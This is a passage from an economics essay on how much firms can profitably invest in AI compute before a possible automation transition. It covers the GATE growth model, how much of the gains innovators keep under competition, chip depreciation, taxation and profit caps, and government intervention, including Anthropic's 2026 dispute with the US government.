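Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts from the technology instead of from spending. Its model, Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, is a loop. Spending on chips, and on research into better chips and algorithms, increases the world's effective compute, which is the number of operations the hardware can perform multiplied by how efficiently software uses them. Training AI on more effective compute lets it do a larger share of the tasks that people do, and running it on more supplies more "digital workers" for each of those tasks. Economic output rises, and part of the extra output pays for more compute.

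The amount of compute needed for full automation is very uncertain. The model's default is that training an AI able to do every task takes about 10^36.5 effective operations, some 60 billion times as many as the largest training run at the start of 2025. The model's documentation, published by Epoch AI, gives a range from 10^33 to 10^41. In the model, between a threshold and full automation, each tenfold increase in compute automates the same additional share of tasks.

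Tasks that AI can't do yet hold back the whole economy because the model treats tasks as complements, the way a restaurant with unlimited cooks still needs waiters. The strength of this effect depends on a parameter ρ, which is −0.65 by default. If AI does a share *f* of all tasks in unlimited amounts and people move to the others, the economy's effective labor is (1 − *f*)^(1/ρ − 1) times its original level, or about 2.5 times at 30 percent automation, 5.8 times at 50 percent and 345 times at 90 percent. Most of the gain comes as automation nears completion, so it is worth spending a great deal early on to get there sooner.

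The model then finds the spending path that is best for the population as a whole. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, put the best level of AI investment for 2025 at $25 trillion, or 24 percent of world output. That is about 65 times what the five largest technology firms spent on all their long-lived assets that year. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and Potlogea and Ho expect much of that to go to AI once it can do all their work. If so, reaching full automation sooner can justify enormous spending now. For a firm, the wages that AI displaces are potential revenue, although society as a whole gains only the extra output.

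The result holds up fairly well when the model includes some obstacles to investment. Potlogea and Ho first accounted for AI developers not capturing all the benefits of their research. This lowered the perceived effect of research spending by a factor of ten, yet investment in 2025 barely changed. When they also assumed that investors saw an even chance that AI would never do more than 30 percent of tasks, investment fell to about 15 percent of world output, or roughly $16 trillion.

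That is still far above what anyone is spending, but both changes are milder than they sound. The first applies only to research on chips and software and doesn't reduce what the builder of a data center expects to earn, which probably helps explain why it made so little difference. In the second, even the disappointing outcome has AI doing 30 percent of all tasks, which by the formula above could more than double the economy's effective labor. Neither change includes an outcome in which AI succeeds but the people who paid for the compute get little in return.

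### Objections to the model

Most of the published criticism concerns whether the model's growth is too fast or too slow. The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discuss the model in their podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*. The default run has the world economy growing by 23 percent in 2027, and before reading the paper they put the chance of that at about one in a thousand. They also find the link between compute and automation, which they consider the essential part of the model, poorly justified. Another complaint is that the model uses a single number for how well any task can substitute for any other, so it treats trimming a hedge and driving a bus as no more or less substitutable than washing hair and cutting it. Fradkin adds that macroeconomists make this kind of assumption all the time.

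Potlogea and Ho agree that 23 percent growth in 2027 is extremely unlikely. When they add the two changes described above and assume that workers never move out of automated tasks, growth is 12 percent a year by the time AI can do 40 percent of tasks. That is similar to the fastest growth in East Asian economies in the twentieth century. They resist adding many more obstacles because at some point they would be forcing the model to give the answer they wanted.

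Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), the post announcing the model, reports that the default run immediately puts 20 percent of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI, and calls this unrealistic. It attributes the result to simplifications such as the assumption that AI without a body can replace people at every task, when in practice it would need robots and other equipment. Some of the error may also be computational, since a shorter guide from Epoch AI warns that the program can fail to find the true optimum for some settings. In a later summary of its work, Epoch AI lists calibrating the model with real-world data as still to be done.

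Ryan Greenblatt, who works on forecasting AI progress, objects from the other direction. He thinks the model's assumptions amount to ignoring AI that is faster or better than people, which could speed up research or the building of chip factories. The model's 95th-percentile scenario was much slower than his own median forecast. He had spent about three hours on the paper and website, and wasn't always sure which effects the model included.

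Potlogea and Ho take comfort in drawing criticism from both sides, which does suggest that they haven't simply built in one camp's assumptions. But opposite criticisms don't show that the truth lies between them. Even if the model is right about growth, it could still be a poor guide for a firm, because the speed of growth isn't the only thing that matters to an investor.

### Who collects the gain

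The $25 trillion is the best choice for an imaginary planner who controls the world's output and spends it to benefit a typical household. The planner counts all the wealth created by building more compute as a return, whoever receives it. No company in the model has to sell anything, and according to the paper, the model also leaves out competition between AI firms, market power, prices, wages and interest rates.

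In a review published by Epoch AI, the economist Ben Golub defends the planner as a reasonable place to start, noting that a market would give the same result if markets were complete enough and investors in research were properly paid for the benefits they create. He recommends adding taxes and subsidies, which could greatly change the timing of automation. Where the winner takes most of the market, he says, firms might spend too much on research in the short run to strengthen their claim on later monopoly profits. He also doubts that society necessarily wants more AI research than firms provide, because neither the planner nor the firms take account of harms such as political instability or the loss of control over weapons.

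The gap between $25 trillion and actual spending gives some reason to doubt the model. If the model were right and owners kept even a modest part of the gains, the next dollar of AI investment should be extraordinarily profitable. Potlogea and Ho aren't entirely sure why actual investment is so much lower. They suggest that investors may expect regulation to slow the use of AI, or governments to impose punitive taxes on unusually high returns. Other possible reasons are the unknown cost of automating physical work, people's tendency to assume that things will stay normal, and mistakes in the model that investors can see. Potlogea and Ho still think the results should move people at least somewhat towards believing that investment is too low. Even if it is too low for society, it may not be too low for a firm, since expected taxes and regulation would be good reasons for the firm to hold back.

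Firms in Wachter and Wachter's model do earn money from their capital, but the model also makes the equally important assumption that the price of the AI sector's output stays the same however much the sector produces. A boom raises output by 93 percent before firms can add any capital. If competition then pushed the price down by 48 percent, the last dollar of capital would earn what it did before, Ω would be 1, and the chance of a boom would give firms no reason to build more.

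If prices fell more steeply in a boom, a nearer boom would lower the best level of investment. Suppose a boom would halve what the owner earns from the last dollar of capital, either because prices collapse or because the new AI runs best on new chips. With a 50 percent chance of such a boom, Ω is 0.75, and the best capital stock is 35 percent smaller than if the firm expected no boom.

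## How much of the value a firm can keep against its competitors

Suppose a firm discovers how to do for $20 a job that used to cost $100. While it alone knows the method, it can charge $99 and keep almost all of the $80 gain. When a rival copies the method and can do the job for $25, the price falls to about $25, so the inventor keeps $5 of the gain and customers get $75. When a third firm finds a way to do the job for $15, the inventor earns nothing, and the machines it bought for the old method lose most of their value. Society is better off at every step, but the gain has moved from the inventor to its customers. The appropriable share in the formula for *W* is the share of the gain that the owner still keeps after this competition.

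### What innovators have kept in the past

The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2.2 percent of the value that their innovations created between 1948 and 2001. When a better method lowers a firm's costs, the firm keeps more of the saving the less it cuts its price. Nordhaus therefore estimated the share that producers kept by comparing productivity with prices and profits across American business outside farming.

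Nordhaus estimated that a firm keeps about 7 percent of the value of an innovation when it is new, and judged that the profits then shrink by about 20 percent a year as others catch up. At a discount rate of 10 percent, a permanent gain of $100 a year is worth $1,000 today. A profit that starts at $7 a year and shrinks by 20 percent a year is worth 7/0.30, or about $23. That is 2.3 percent of the gain, close to his own estimate of the overall share. Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, extended the estimates to major industries and again found that producers kept only a minuscule fraction of the value.

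If a firm kept 2.2 percent of the gain from a batch of chips, and if the state took nothing and a dollar kept its worth, the gross gain would have to be more than 45 times the purchase price for *W* to exceed 1. But the figure is an average across half a century of innovations, most of which rivals could copy without spending billions of dollars. It also counts only Schumpeterian profits, the profits from innovation beyond an ordinary return on capital. A data center that earns exactly its required return repays its owner but adds nothing to these profits. So the estimate is too pessimistic as a guide to a chip's total earnings, but it does give reason to doubt that a firm would keep enough of the extra gain to lift *W* above 1.

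### Why a few firms can hold prices above cost

In Dwarkesh Patel's February 2026 interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued that AI developers can expect lasting profits. He predicted an industry of three or perhaps four firms, because entry requires enormous capital and rare skills. He compared it to cloud computing, where a few providers earn margins that are neither astronomical nor zero, and added that AI models differ from one another more than cloud services do. He called the likely outcome a Cournot equilibrium.

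In Cournot competition, each firm decides how much to produce, and the price settles at the level where customers buy the total amount. Suppose three developers sell identical units of AI work that cost $20 each to supply, and the price is $100 − *Q* when they sell *Q* units in total. If each developer sells 20 units, the price is $40 and each makes a profit of 20 × $20 = $400. If one of them sold 21 units instead, the price would fall to $39 and its profit would be 21 × $19 = $399. Selling 19 would also give it $399. None of the three can gain by changing its output alone, so the price stays at twice the cost without any agreement between them.

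With *n* firms in this example, each sells 80/(*n* + 1) units, and together they keep a share 2/(*n* + 2) of the total gain:

| Firms | Price | Profit per firm | Firms' share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 | $1,600 | 67% |
| 3 | $40 | $400 | 40% |
| 4 | $36 | $256 | 33% |
| 10 | $27 | $53 | 17% |

If training a model adds a fixed cost of $300 per firm, each of the three firms clears $100. A fourth firm would earn $256 before training costs and lose $44 after them, so it stays out. Amodei similarly said that a newcomer with $100 billion would mainly push margins down. After training costs, the three firms' owners together keep $300 of the example's $2,100 net gain, or one-seventh.

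The result depends on Cournot's assumption that firms commit to quantities. If each firm could serve any number of customers at its posted price, a firm charging $39 would take every customer from firms charging $40, and undercutting would continue until the price was near $20. Developers buy compute well before they know demand, which temporarily limits how much they can sell. The assumption is therefore reasonable when compute is scarce, but much less so when developers have idle chips.

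### Whether margins last without a better model

Patel objected that three leading firms already existed and were losing money. Amodei answered with deliberately rough numbers. A model costs $1 billion to train, then brings in $4 billion the next year and costs $1 billion to run, for a profit of $2 billion over its life. That same year, the company also spends $10 billion training the next model, so it loses $7 billion. He expects the losses to end when training budgets stop growing so fast. He said compute was growing about threefold a year, and that because no economy can grow at that pace, spending on each new model must eventually level off.

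Patel replied that training the next model is part of the cost of selling the current one, because a developer that stopped training would have perhaps two months of profit before its margins disappeared. The price a developer can charge is limited by how much better its model is than the alternatives, so in his view the industry will always need rapid progress and can never reach the steady state that Amodei described.

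In the three-firm example, suppose anyone can run a free model for $25 a unit, and customers will pay $10 more for the better, paid model. The three developers can then charge no more than $35. They sell 65 units and make $975 between them, or $325 each, which barely covers the $300 of training. If the free model catches up completely, the price falls to $25 and each developer makes $125, too little to train another model. Having only three developers doesn't protect their profits, because the free model also competes with them.

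Amodei argued that the profits would survive in a steady state because high entry costs and differences between models would remain. But he conceded one exception. If AI can itself produce AI models, the ability to make them could spread throughout the economy, and he didn't know what would happen in a world where "anyone can build anything". He said that world would come long after what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center. Patel argued that AI research depends heavily on raw intelligence, which would then be abundant, and that ideas in the field already spread unusually fast.

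This exception matters a great deal to an investor, because *W* is the value of an asset after the transition. Amodei's argument is strongest for the years before the transition, when a frontier model takes billions of dollars and scarce researchers, so it supports high earnings (π in the formula). It gives much weaker support to a large *W*. A developer could start with a 40 percent share of the gains and lose half of its remaining share every year. At a 10 percent discount rate, it would keep about 5 percent of the present value of a permanent gain, which is closer to Nordhaus's estimate than to Cournot's.

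### Prices, margins and open models

Amodei's margins were illustrative, and public accounts don't yet show whether each model makes money. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, notes that Anthropic's operating losses exceeded $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of nearly $4.6 billion. By September 2026 the company reportedly expected a second consecutive quarter of positive adjusted operating income. These figures could come from a business whose models each make money while the next one costs far more, or from one that sold its models too cheaply.

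Evidence on prices is better. Developers charge business customers by the token, a short piece of text that a model reads or writes. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, studied Microsoft's Azure cloud and OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives software makers access to hundreds of models. The price of matching the best models of 2023 had fallen about a thousandfold, but the average price customers paid per token hardly changed because many of them moved to better models. That fits Patel's view that customers pay developers for being ahead, and it means developers who stayed ahead didn't have to cut their prices.

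The leading model on OpenRouter typically held first place for only a few months, and Anthropic, Google and xAI each led the market at some point in 2025. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the standard index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086. A monopoly scores 10,000 on this index, two equal firms 5,000 and five equal firms 2,000. In the Cournot example, going from two firms to five lowers the firms' combined share of the gain from 50 to 29 percent.

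Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are the closest match to the free model in the example. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) cites DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that performed broadly as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o at about a twentieth of the price. According to Nagle and Yue (2025), the best open models typically catch up with the best closed ones within months. Yet closed models handled about 80 percent of the tokens on OpenRouter despite costing six times as much. Customers may be paying for reliability or security, or out of habit, none of which benchmarks measure. They may also be slow to switch, in which case the closed developers' margins are less secure than their market share suggests. OpenRouter covers just under 1 percent of the market, and its users can change models unusually easily, so customers elsewhere are probably more loyal.

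Falling prices would weaken the case for building before a boom. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the short-run price elasticity of demand is just above one, so a 10 percent price cut raises the number of tokens sold by slightly more than 10 percent and leaves customers' total spending almost unchanged. In Wachter and Wachter's model the price stays fixed, so the boom raises both AI output and the earnings of the last dollar of capital by 93 percent. If the elasticity were 1.1 and competition passed the extra output on to customers, the price would fall by 45 percent and that dollar would earn only 6 percent more. At an elasticity of 2, it would earn 39 percent more.

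The estimate is rough for this purpose because it comes from daily price differences between companies offering the same model. Customers can switch between these companies at once, so the estimate probably overstates how much the whole market responds within a few days. Over several years, though, businesses can redesign their work around cheaper AI, and AI that can do most jobs would have far more uses than today's. A firm that wants to build early for a coming boom needs to believe that demand will respond much more strongly than it has so far.

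### Who collects the rent

Economic rent is income beyond what an owner needs to keep supplying something, and it tends to go to whoever holds the input that others can't easily reproduce. Suppose four developers have equally good models, and each can earn $50,000 a year from a chip after paying for power. If they want a million chips and owners have only 800,000, the developers bid against each other until renting a chip costs nearly $50,000 a year, and the owners get almost all of the income. If owners have 1.2 million chips, 200,000 stand idle and the rental price falls until it barely covers upkeep. The developers then keep the rest of the $50,000, unless competition forces them to pass it on to customers through lower prices.

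People who agree on this logic still disagree about which part will stay scarce. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) argues that it will be the trained model and its brand, because anyone can rent broadly similar chips. It describes valuations as a bet that the markup will last, and says the size of the markup depends on the market staying concentrated. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) argues instead that cloud owners hold the strong position. Cloud providers spent years obtaining the security authorizations that government work requires, and moving a company's data to another cloud is slow and expensive, while switching to another model can be quick. Neither paper supports its argument about market structure with measured returns.

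Anthropic's contracts suggest that cloud owners can keep some of the value from AI. In 2025, 47 percent of Anthropic's revenue passed through cloud companies' marketplaces, and their fees took about 16 percent of those sales, by Peterson's account. Anthropic also owes at least $518 billion for infrastructure over roughly a decade, and about 80 percent of that is due regardless of how much capacity it uses. As long as Anthropic can pay, its suppliers therefore collect before its shareholders do. A chip maker can do even better while its customers have few alternatives. Nvidia, the main designer of AI chips, reported a gross margin of about 75 percent for its 2025 fiscal year. Cloud companies that buy those chips give up part of the rent in the purchase price, as do data-center builders that pay a premium for a site with power.

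Peterson also calculated the revenue developers would need to justify their valuations. OpenAI was valued at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. With a required return of 15 percent and 25 cents of each sales dollar left as cash once the business matures, the two firms would together need $2.79 trillion of yearly revenue after ten years. With a 10 percent return and 40 cents left over, they would need $733 billion. Peterson assumes, for illustration, that customers worldwide will spend $5 trillion on AI software and services in 2036. The two firms would then need 56 percent of that spending in the first case and 15 percent in the second.

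Each developer in the Cournot example makes a profit of $100 on sales of $800, a margin of 12.5%, which is half of Peterson's lower margin. Cheaper training or greater differences between models would raise this margin. If developers charge more, however, the firms that build products on their models buy less. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), which also uses a Cournot model, a fee per token raises those firms' production costs, so they produce less and use fewer tokens.

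Firms that own what AI needs to reach customers can also claim a share of the gain. OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments to the biotechnology company Ginkgo, whose automated laboratory ran them and cut the production cost of one protein system by 40 percent. Ginkgo sells the resulting product, and the public doesn't know whether OpenAI receives a share of the sales. The robot maker Figure went further and developed its own AI because it found that OpenAI's broad aims didn't match its need for models built around its robots. If the firms that use AI also compete hard with one another, as the drug companies did in the earlier example, the gain passes through them too, to the final customers.

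### What happens to chips bought before the transition

An owner of older chips gains when new models can do valuable work on them and new chips are slow to arrive, but loses when AI soon helps to design chips that do the same work far more cheaply. Both could happen within a few years of each other, so the owner's return depends on which comes first and by how long.

Take the $100 batch of chips again, and suppose its $35 a year is what remains from $45 of sales after $10 for power and hosting. At the transition, better models triple the sales to $135, and the batch earns $125. If better chips then arrive in quantity and make the old ones worthless, the value of the batch at the transition depends on how long the shortage lasted:

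| Length of the shortage | Worth of the $100 batch at the transition |
|---|---|
| 6 months | $57 |
| 1 year | $105 |
| 2 years | $180 |

With these numbers, *W* exceeds 1 only if the shortage lasts at least 11 months. If sales rose tenfold instead, about three months would be enough.

Even moderately better new chips can sharply reduce what old ones earn. Once the new chips are plentiful, competition pushes the price of AI work down to what it costs on them. A new $100 batch has to bring in $45 a year, $35 for the investment and $10 for power and hosting. If it does twice the work of an old batch for the same money, the old batch can sell only $22.50 of work a year and keeps $12.50 after its own running costs. If it does more than 4.5 times the work, the old batch can't cover its running costs, and the owner switches it off even though the chips still work.

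Better software reduces the value of old chips less than better chips do, because it usually runs on old chips too. Old chips stay as competitive with new ones as before, and their owners' earnings depend on whether customers spend more in total. Old chips hold their value less well when power is scarce than when chips are scarce. A data center with a fixed power supply has reason to replace them as soon as new ones do more work per watt, and most of the gain then goes to whoever owns the site.

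AI could design a much better chip in weeks, but factories would still have to make it in large numbers, and new factories take years to build. That delay is the best reason to expect older chips to gain value at first. This reason is weaker if existing factories can switch to the new designs within months, or if chip makers have already added capacity because they also expected the transition.

### Firms that neither build nor host AI

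Existing firms can lose value long before a new technology takes any of their customers. In *The IT Revolution and the Stock Market*, Greenwood and Jovanovic (1999) argued that this happened in the 1970s. Young, private companies often develop a new technology, and the stock market doesn't count their value until they list or a listed firm buys them. Meanwhile, investors mark down the large, old firms that they expect to stick with the old methods. In *The Information-Technology Revolution and the Stock Market*, Hobijn and Jovanovic (2001) write that new capital destroys old capital "with a lag", but that the prospect of this lowers the old capital's value right away.

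The formula for *V* gives the same result. The $100 building's $13 a year just covers a 10 percent required return and 3 percent depreciation when nobody expects any change. If news then arrives of a technology with a 10 percent chance per year of reducing the building's value to $20, its value falls at once to (13 + 2)/0.23, or about $65, even though its tenants still pay the same rent and will keep paying it for ten years on average. A firm would no longer put up such a building for $100.

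*Technology and the Stock Market* (Jovanovic, 2000) reports that the American stock market was worth 113 percent of a year's output in 1968 and 45 percent in 1974. It stayed near the lower level for a decade and reached 132 percent by 1996. Firms already listed in 1968 accounted for less than a fifth of the rise after 1981, and the rest came from firms that listed later, such as Microsoft in 1986.

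The 1973 oil shock is the obvious rival explanation. Jovanovic answers that higher oil prices should have hurt current profits more than distant ones, so share prices should have risen relative to output, and that shares in oil-dependent industries fell no more than others. His best evidence is that shares fell most in the industries that relied most on information technology. But this is one episode, and rising inflation and interest rates at the time could also have depressed share prices. His explanation also rests on the demanding assumption that investors in 1973 foresaw a computer boom more than a decade away.

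Even if the explanation is right, old firms can decline slowly. Companies that listed before 1935 lost 2.2 percent of their share of the market each year before 1974 and 3.4 percent each year after. At the faster rate, their share halves in about 20 years. A transition that automates most work within a few years would leave old firms far less time to adapt.

This time, some of the largest listed firms, such as Alphabet and Microsoft, are building the new technology themselves, so the overall market needn't fall even if many of the firms in it do. Investors already seem to price AI into ordinary firms. *AI Premium* (Borri, Tsyvinski and Liu, 2026) finds that the stock-market premium linked to AI extends to consumer-facing and capital-heavy companies outside technology. The lower value of old capital gives a grocery chain a reason to stop building warehouses designed around today's staff, but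 a much weaker reason to give up sites close to its customers, because competitors can't copy those locations with better software.

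## Taxes, profit caps and nationalization

A firm that beats its competitors can still lose the gain to a government, which might tax its profits, demand a stake, control whom it sells to, or take over the whole company. In the formula for *W*, all of these lower the share the state leaves the firm. They affect investment long before they happen, because a firm deciding today whether to buy chips has to guess how much a future government will let it keep.

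### Why the design of a tax matters more than its rate

Suppose a project costs $100 today. In a year it pays $380 with a chance of one in four, and $20 otherwise. The expected payment is $110, so the project breaks even at a required return of 10 percent. The government can tax it at 50 percent in several ways. It can take half of the $280 gain if the project succeeds and refund nothing on the $80 loss if it fails. It can take half of the gain and refund half of the loss. Or it can use a cash-flow tax, under which it pays half of the $100 at the start and takes half of the payment a year later.

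| Tax at 50 percent | Owner pays now | Owner gets if it succeeds | Owner gets if it fails | Value today of expected receipts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100 | $380 | $20 | $100 |
| On gains only | $100 | $240 | $20 | $68 |
| On gains, with half of losses refunded | $100 | $240 | $60 | $95 |
| Cash-flow tax | $50 | $190 | $10 | $50 |

Under the cash-flow tax the project still breaks even, as the economist E. Cary Brown showed in 1948. The government in effect pays half the cost and takes half the receipts, which leaves the owner with a half-size version of the same project. If the full-size project was worth doing, so is the half-size one. On a better project, which costs $100 and is worth $150, the government takes half of the $50 surplus and the owner still gains $25.

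Taxing gains without refunding losses makes the project not worth funding, because one success has to cover three failures and the government shares only in the success. Refunding half of the losses removes most of the shortfall. The remaining $5 comes from taxing the ordinary 10 percent return, which the owner needs to break even.

American tax law is close to a cash-flow tax for chips, since firms can deduct the full cost of most equipment in the first year, but they deduct the cost of a data-center building over 39 years. Alphabet can use its deductions against search profits immediately. A developer with no taxable profits has to carry the loss forward without interest, and if it fails, it never uses the deduction. Alphabet's tax treatment is therefore roughly that in the last row of the table, while a stand-alone developer's is closer to that in the second.

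Brown's result also requires a constant tax rate. Suppose the firm deducts the $100 at today's federal rate of 21 percent, and the government then raises the rate to 60 percent because AI profits have become enormous. The owner pays $79 now and keeps 40 percent of the receipts, which is worth $40 today. A firm that expects the increase will turn down the project, even though neither rate would deter it if held constant.

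A high tax rate on profits can still favor investment, as Britain's tax on North Sea oil and gas did in 2022. That year the government added a 25 percent levy to an existing 40 percent tax, but it also granted an allowance that repaid companies about 91 pence of every pound they invested. A company kept only 35 pence of each pound a new field earned, but it paid only about 9 pence of each pound the field cost, so the tax favored drilling. The government then raised the levy twice and withdrew the extra allowance in November 2024. The generous terms had lasted two and a half years, while a new field might produce for twenty.

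### A taking that depends on success

A government would probably impose a special tax on AI profits, or seize AI assets, only if AI made someone very rich. Suppose the $100 batch of chips from the earlier example, with a 30 percent chance of a transition each year, is equally likely to be worth $300 or nothing after the transition. The average is $150, and the batch is worth $123 today. If owners expect the government to leave them no more than the original $100 in the good outcome, the average falls to $50 and the value today to $77, so the firm no longer buys. Even though the government takes only gains above the purchase price, the chips are a bad investment, because owners needed the $300 outcome to make up for the chance of ending with nothing.

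If the good outcome were certain, the same cap would leave the batch worth exactly $100. A cap on gains therefore hurts a risky investment far more than a safe one, even if officials consider the cap generous.

The economists Sergei Guriev, Anton Kolotilin and Konstantin Sonin studied nationalizations of oil companies around the world between 1960 and 2006, and found that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. The finding about prices is bad news for AI investors, because owners tended to lose their assets when those assets were worth most. The finding about institutions is more reassuring for firms in countries with strong courts, though the study mostly covers foreign-owned oil companies, whose owners have few votes in the countries where the companies drill.

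### Oil wells, forests and what pays quickly

The threat of losing an asset gives its owner a reason to use it up faster and a reason to invest less in it, and the two can conflict. Suppose an oil company faces a 10 percent chance each year of losing its field without compensation. At an interest rate of 10 percent, the company would normally leave a barrel in the ground for a year if it expected the price to rise by more than 10 percent. With the threat, the price would have to rise by 22 percent, so the company pumps sooner. But pumping requires wells. If a new well costs $100 and its output is worth $25 in the first year and declines by 15 percent a year, the threat reduces the well's value from $100 to $71. So the company pumps its existing wells faster but doesn't drill new ones.

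Henning Bohn and Robert Deacon tested which effect is larger in *Ownership Risk, Investment, and the Use of Natural Resources* (2000). The risk of confiscation can't be observed directly, so they estimated how economy-wide investment varied with the type of government and the amount of political violence and instability. They used the result to build an index of ownership security and checked whether it could explain the use of oil and forests. Countries with less secure ownership had less forest cover, as the simple argument that insecure owners use resources up sooner would suggest, but they extracted oil more slowly. Extracting oil takes much more capital than cutting trees, and owners who feared confiscation didn't invest it.

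This evidence is limited. Unstable countries differ from stable ones in many ways that could slow drilling, such as war and poor roads, but Bohn and Deacon's index attributes all differences in investment associated with bad politics to the threat of losing property. The evidence also compares countries, so it doesn't directly show how a firm should change its plans in response to a threat to its own property. Still, the pattern fits the arithmetic, which also applies to AI.

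With the same 10 percent threat and no transition expected, the $100 batch of chips is worth $78 and the $100 building is worth $57. A developer facing that threat has reason to rent capacity instead of building it, and to favor products that will earn money this year over research that may take five years. It also has reason to sell its existing models as widely as it can, because most of their cost, like that of a drilled well, has already been spent.

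If owners can roughly guess when a policy will take effect, they can act before it does. Suppose the government will take half of what every asset earns, starting in three years. Chips bought today will have produced about two-thirds of their lifetime value by then, so they lose only about 17 percent of it, while chips bought in three years lose 50 percent. The tax makes buying today less valuable, but it reduces the value of waiting by much more, so a firm that planned to buy anyway might buy sooner. If a government talks for years about taxing AI profits, firms could therefore rush to buy chips and put up too few new buildings, which earn most of their value later.

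### Caps that investors accept in advance

OpenAI once limited its investors' gains by contract. When it set up a profit-making arm in 2019, it capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. Later investors had lower caps, and anything above the caps went to the nonprofit that controlled the company. An investor who gave OpenAI a 2 percent chance of success needed a payoff of at least 50 times the stake to break even, so the investment could be worthwhile with a cap of 100 but not with a cap of 40, however large the eventual gain.

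OpenAI replaced its capped-profit structure with ordinary shares in October 2025. Investors who put in money in 2024 had the right to reclaim it if the company failed to restructure within two years. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, had written to employees that the capped structure made sense when one AGI effort might dominate, but not in a world with many strong companies. The nonprofit now owns 26 percent of the stock and can appoint the whole board (Porcaro 2026, *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*). Its claim on everything above the caps has become a claim on about a quarter of the company's value, however large that is. New investors find this much easier to accept, because the price they pay for a share already allows for the nonprofit's stake.

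*The Windfall Clause*, a 2020 proposal by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, would have AI firms promise, before they know which of them will succeed, to donate part of any extraordinary profits. In its sample schedule, a firm donates nothing from profits up to 0.1 percent of world output, 1 percent of profits between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of profits between 1 and 10 percent, and half of anything above that. If world output is $100 trillion, a firm with a yearly profit of $3 trillion, far more than any company has ever earned, would donate $409 billion, or about 14 percent of its profit.

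A promise on that scale would hardly change what a firm builds today, because it applies only if the owners are already very rich, and it leaves them most of the gain. It would also protect the firm somewhat if a public that expects a share is less likely to demand a bigger one later. But no leading developer is known to have signed such a clause, and the history of OpenAI's profit limits suggests that a firm that did might try to renegotiate when it next needed money.

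### Stakes and control without ownership

The US government has already taken stakes in technology firms, though so far it has given something in return. In August 2025 it acquired about 10 percent of the chip maker Intel for $8.9 billion, at a below-market price per share. Most of that money was grants that Intel had already won but not yet received. The same month, Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from certain chips sold in China in return for export licenses. A charge on revenue takes a larger share of profit, because it ignores costs. On a chip that sells for $100 and costs $70 to make, 15 percent of the revenue is half of the profit.

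Governments can also control a company without owning any of it. In *Soft Nationalization* (2024), Deric Cheng and Corin Katzke of the research group Convergence Analysis argued that the US government is more likely to do this than to take over AI laboratories outright. They expected it to choose from many measures, such as security rules, limits on what a firm may release and seats in its management, and to tighten its control as it came to see AI as a matter of national security. Shareholders would keep their shares, but the shares could lose value. If the government barred a developer from selling its best model to anyone but the government and then set the price itself, shareholders would lose much the same part of the payoff as under a very high tax.

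Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the US government is the closest thing to a test of nationalization. In February, the company refused to let the Department of War use its models without limits beyond the law, which would have allowed uses such as mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump said he had told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the department labeled the company a supply-chain risk. The department also threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law, to make Anthropic hand over an unrestricted version of its Claude model. Fortune (2026) noted that the Biden administration had used the same law in 2023 to obtain information about the safety of AI models, and that forcing a company to supply a product is closer to nationalization than requiring information.

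Anthropic's models then came under export controls, and the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on two of them in late June, according to Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές*, a Greek summary of Politico's reporting. David Linthicum, a cloud industry analyst, told Fortune (2026) in June that anyone betting on these companies should have seen government intervention coming. Nolan reports that a district court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, but that a divided appeals panel upheld the supply-chain label in September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

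The cost of the government's actions to Anthropic's shareholders is hard to separate from the effects of everything else that happened to the company. Anthropic said it could lose billions of dollars, according to MLex's *Anthropic could lose billions from US government retaliation, company says*, but it was seeking quick relief and had reason to stress the damage. Its revenue reached $16.8 billion in the third quarter, up 45 percent from the previous quarter. The newsletter writer thezvi, who reports these figures, considers them disappointing by Anthropic's standards and attributes the shortfall mainly to customers preferring rival models. So far, the company has lost customers and paid legal fees because of the government's actions, but it has kept growing.

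### What Anthropic tells its investors

In its October 2026 prospectus (S-1), Anthropic describes politics as a risk specific to the company, warning that its positions on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc (2026), *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*). It says it could face enforcement that similar rivals do not, but expects to keep speaking out. Possible measures include investigations, licensing restrictions and action against its employees' visas, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic warns Trump administration could target company employees' visas*.

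Some of this is already under way. Besides the supply-chain case, Anthropic lists a Federal Trade Commission inquiry, the White House's framework for unreleased models, and the possible return of export controls. It adds that its deals with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Broadcom could attract antitrust scrutiny. The list also includes AI-specific taxes, Hindustan Times reports. Each of these would cut what the company earns without reducing its computing bills.

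A firm's good behavior wouldn't necessarily protect it from new regulation. Anthropic warns that a serious accident involving any company's advanced AI could trigger "sweeping regulatory responses", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Spreading money across several laboratories therefore protects an investor against choosing the wrong one, but not against regulation that affects them all.

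Accounts of Anthropic's prospectus differ on whether it warns of a government takeover. Nolan lists "possible nationalization" among its political risks, while Porcaro thinks it may omit the danger that the government seizes control of the company cheaply. Both could be right if the prospectus mentions nationalization only in general terms. Either way, investors learn little about how likely nationalization is. Companies disclose almost any risk, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, and they rarely give probabilities.

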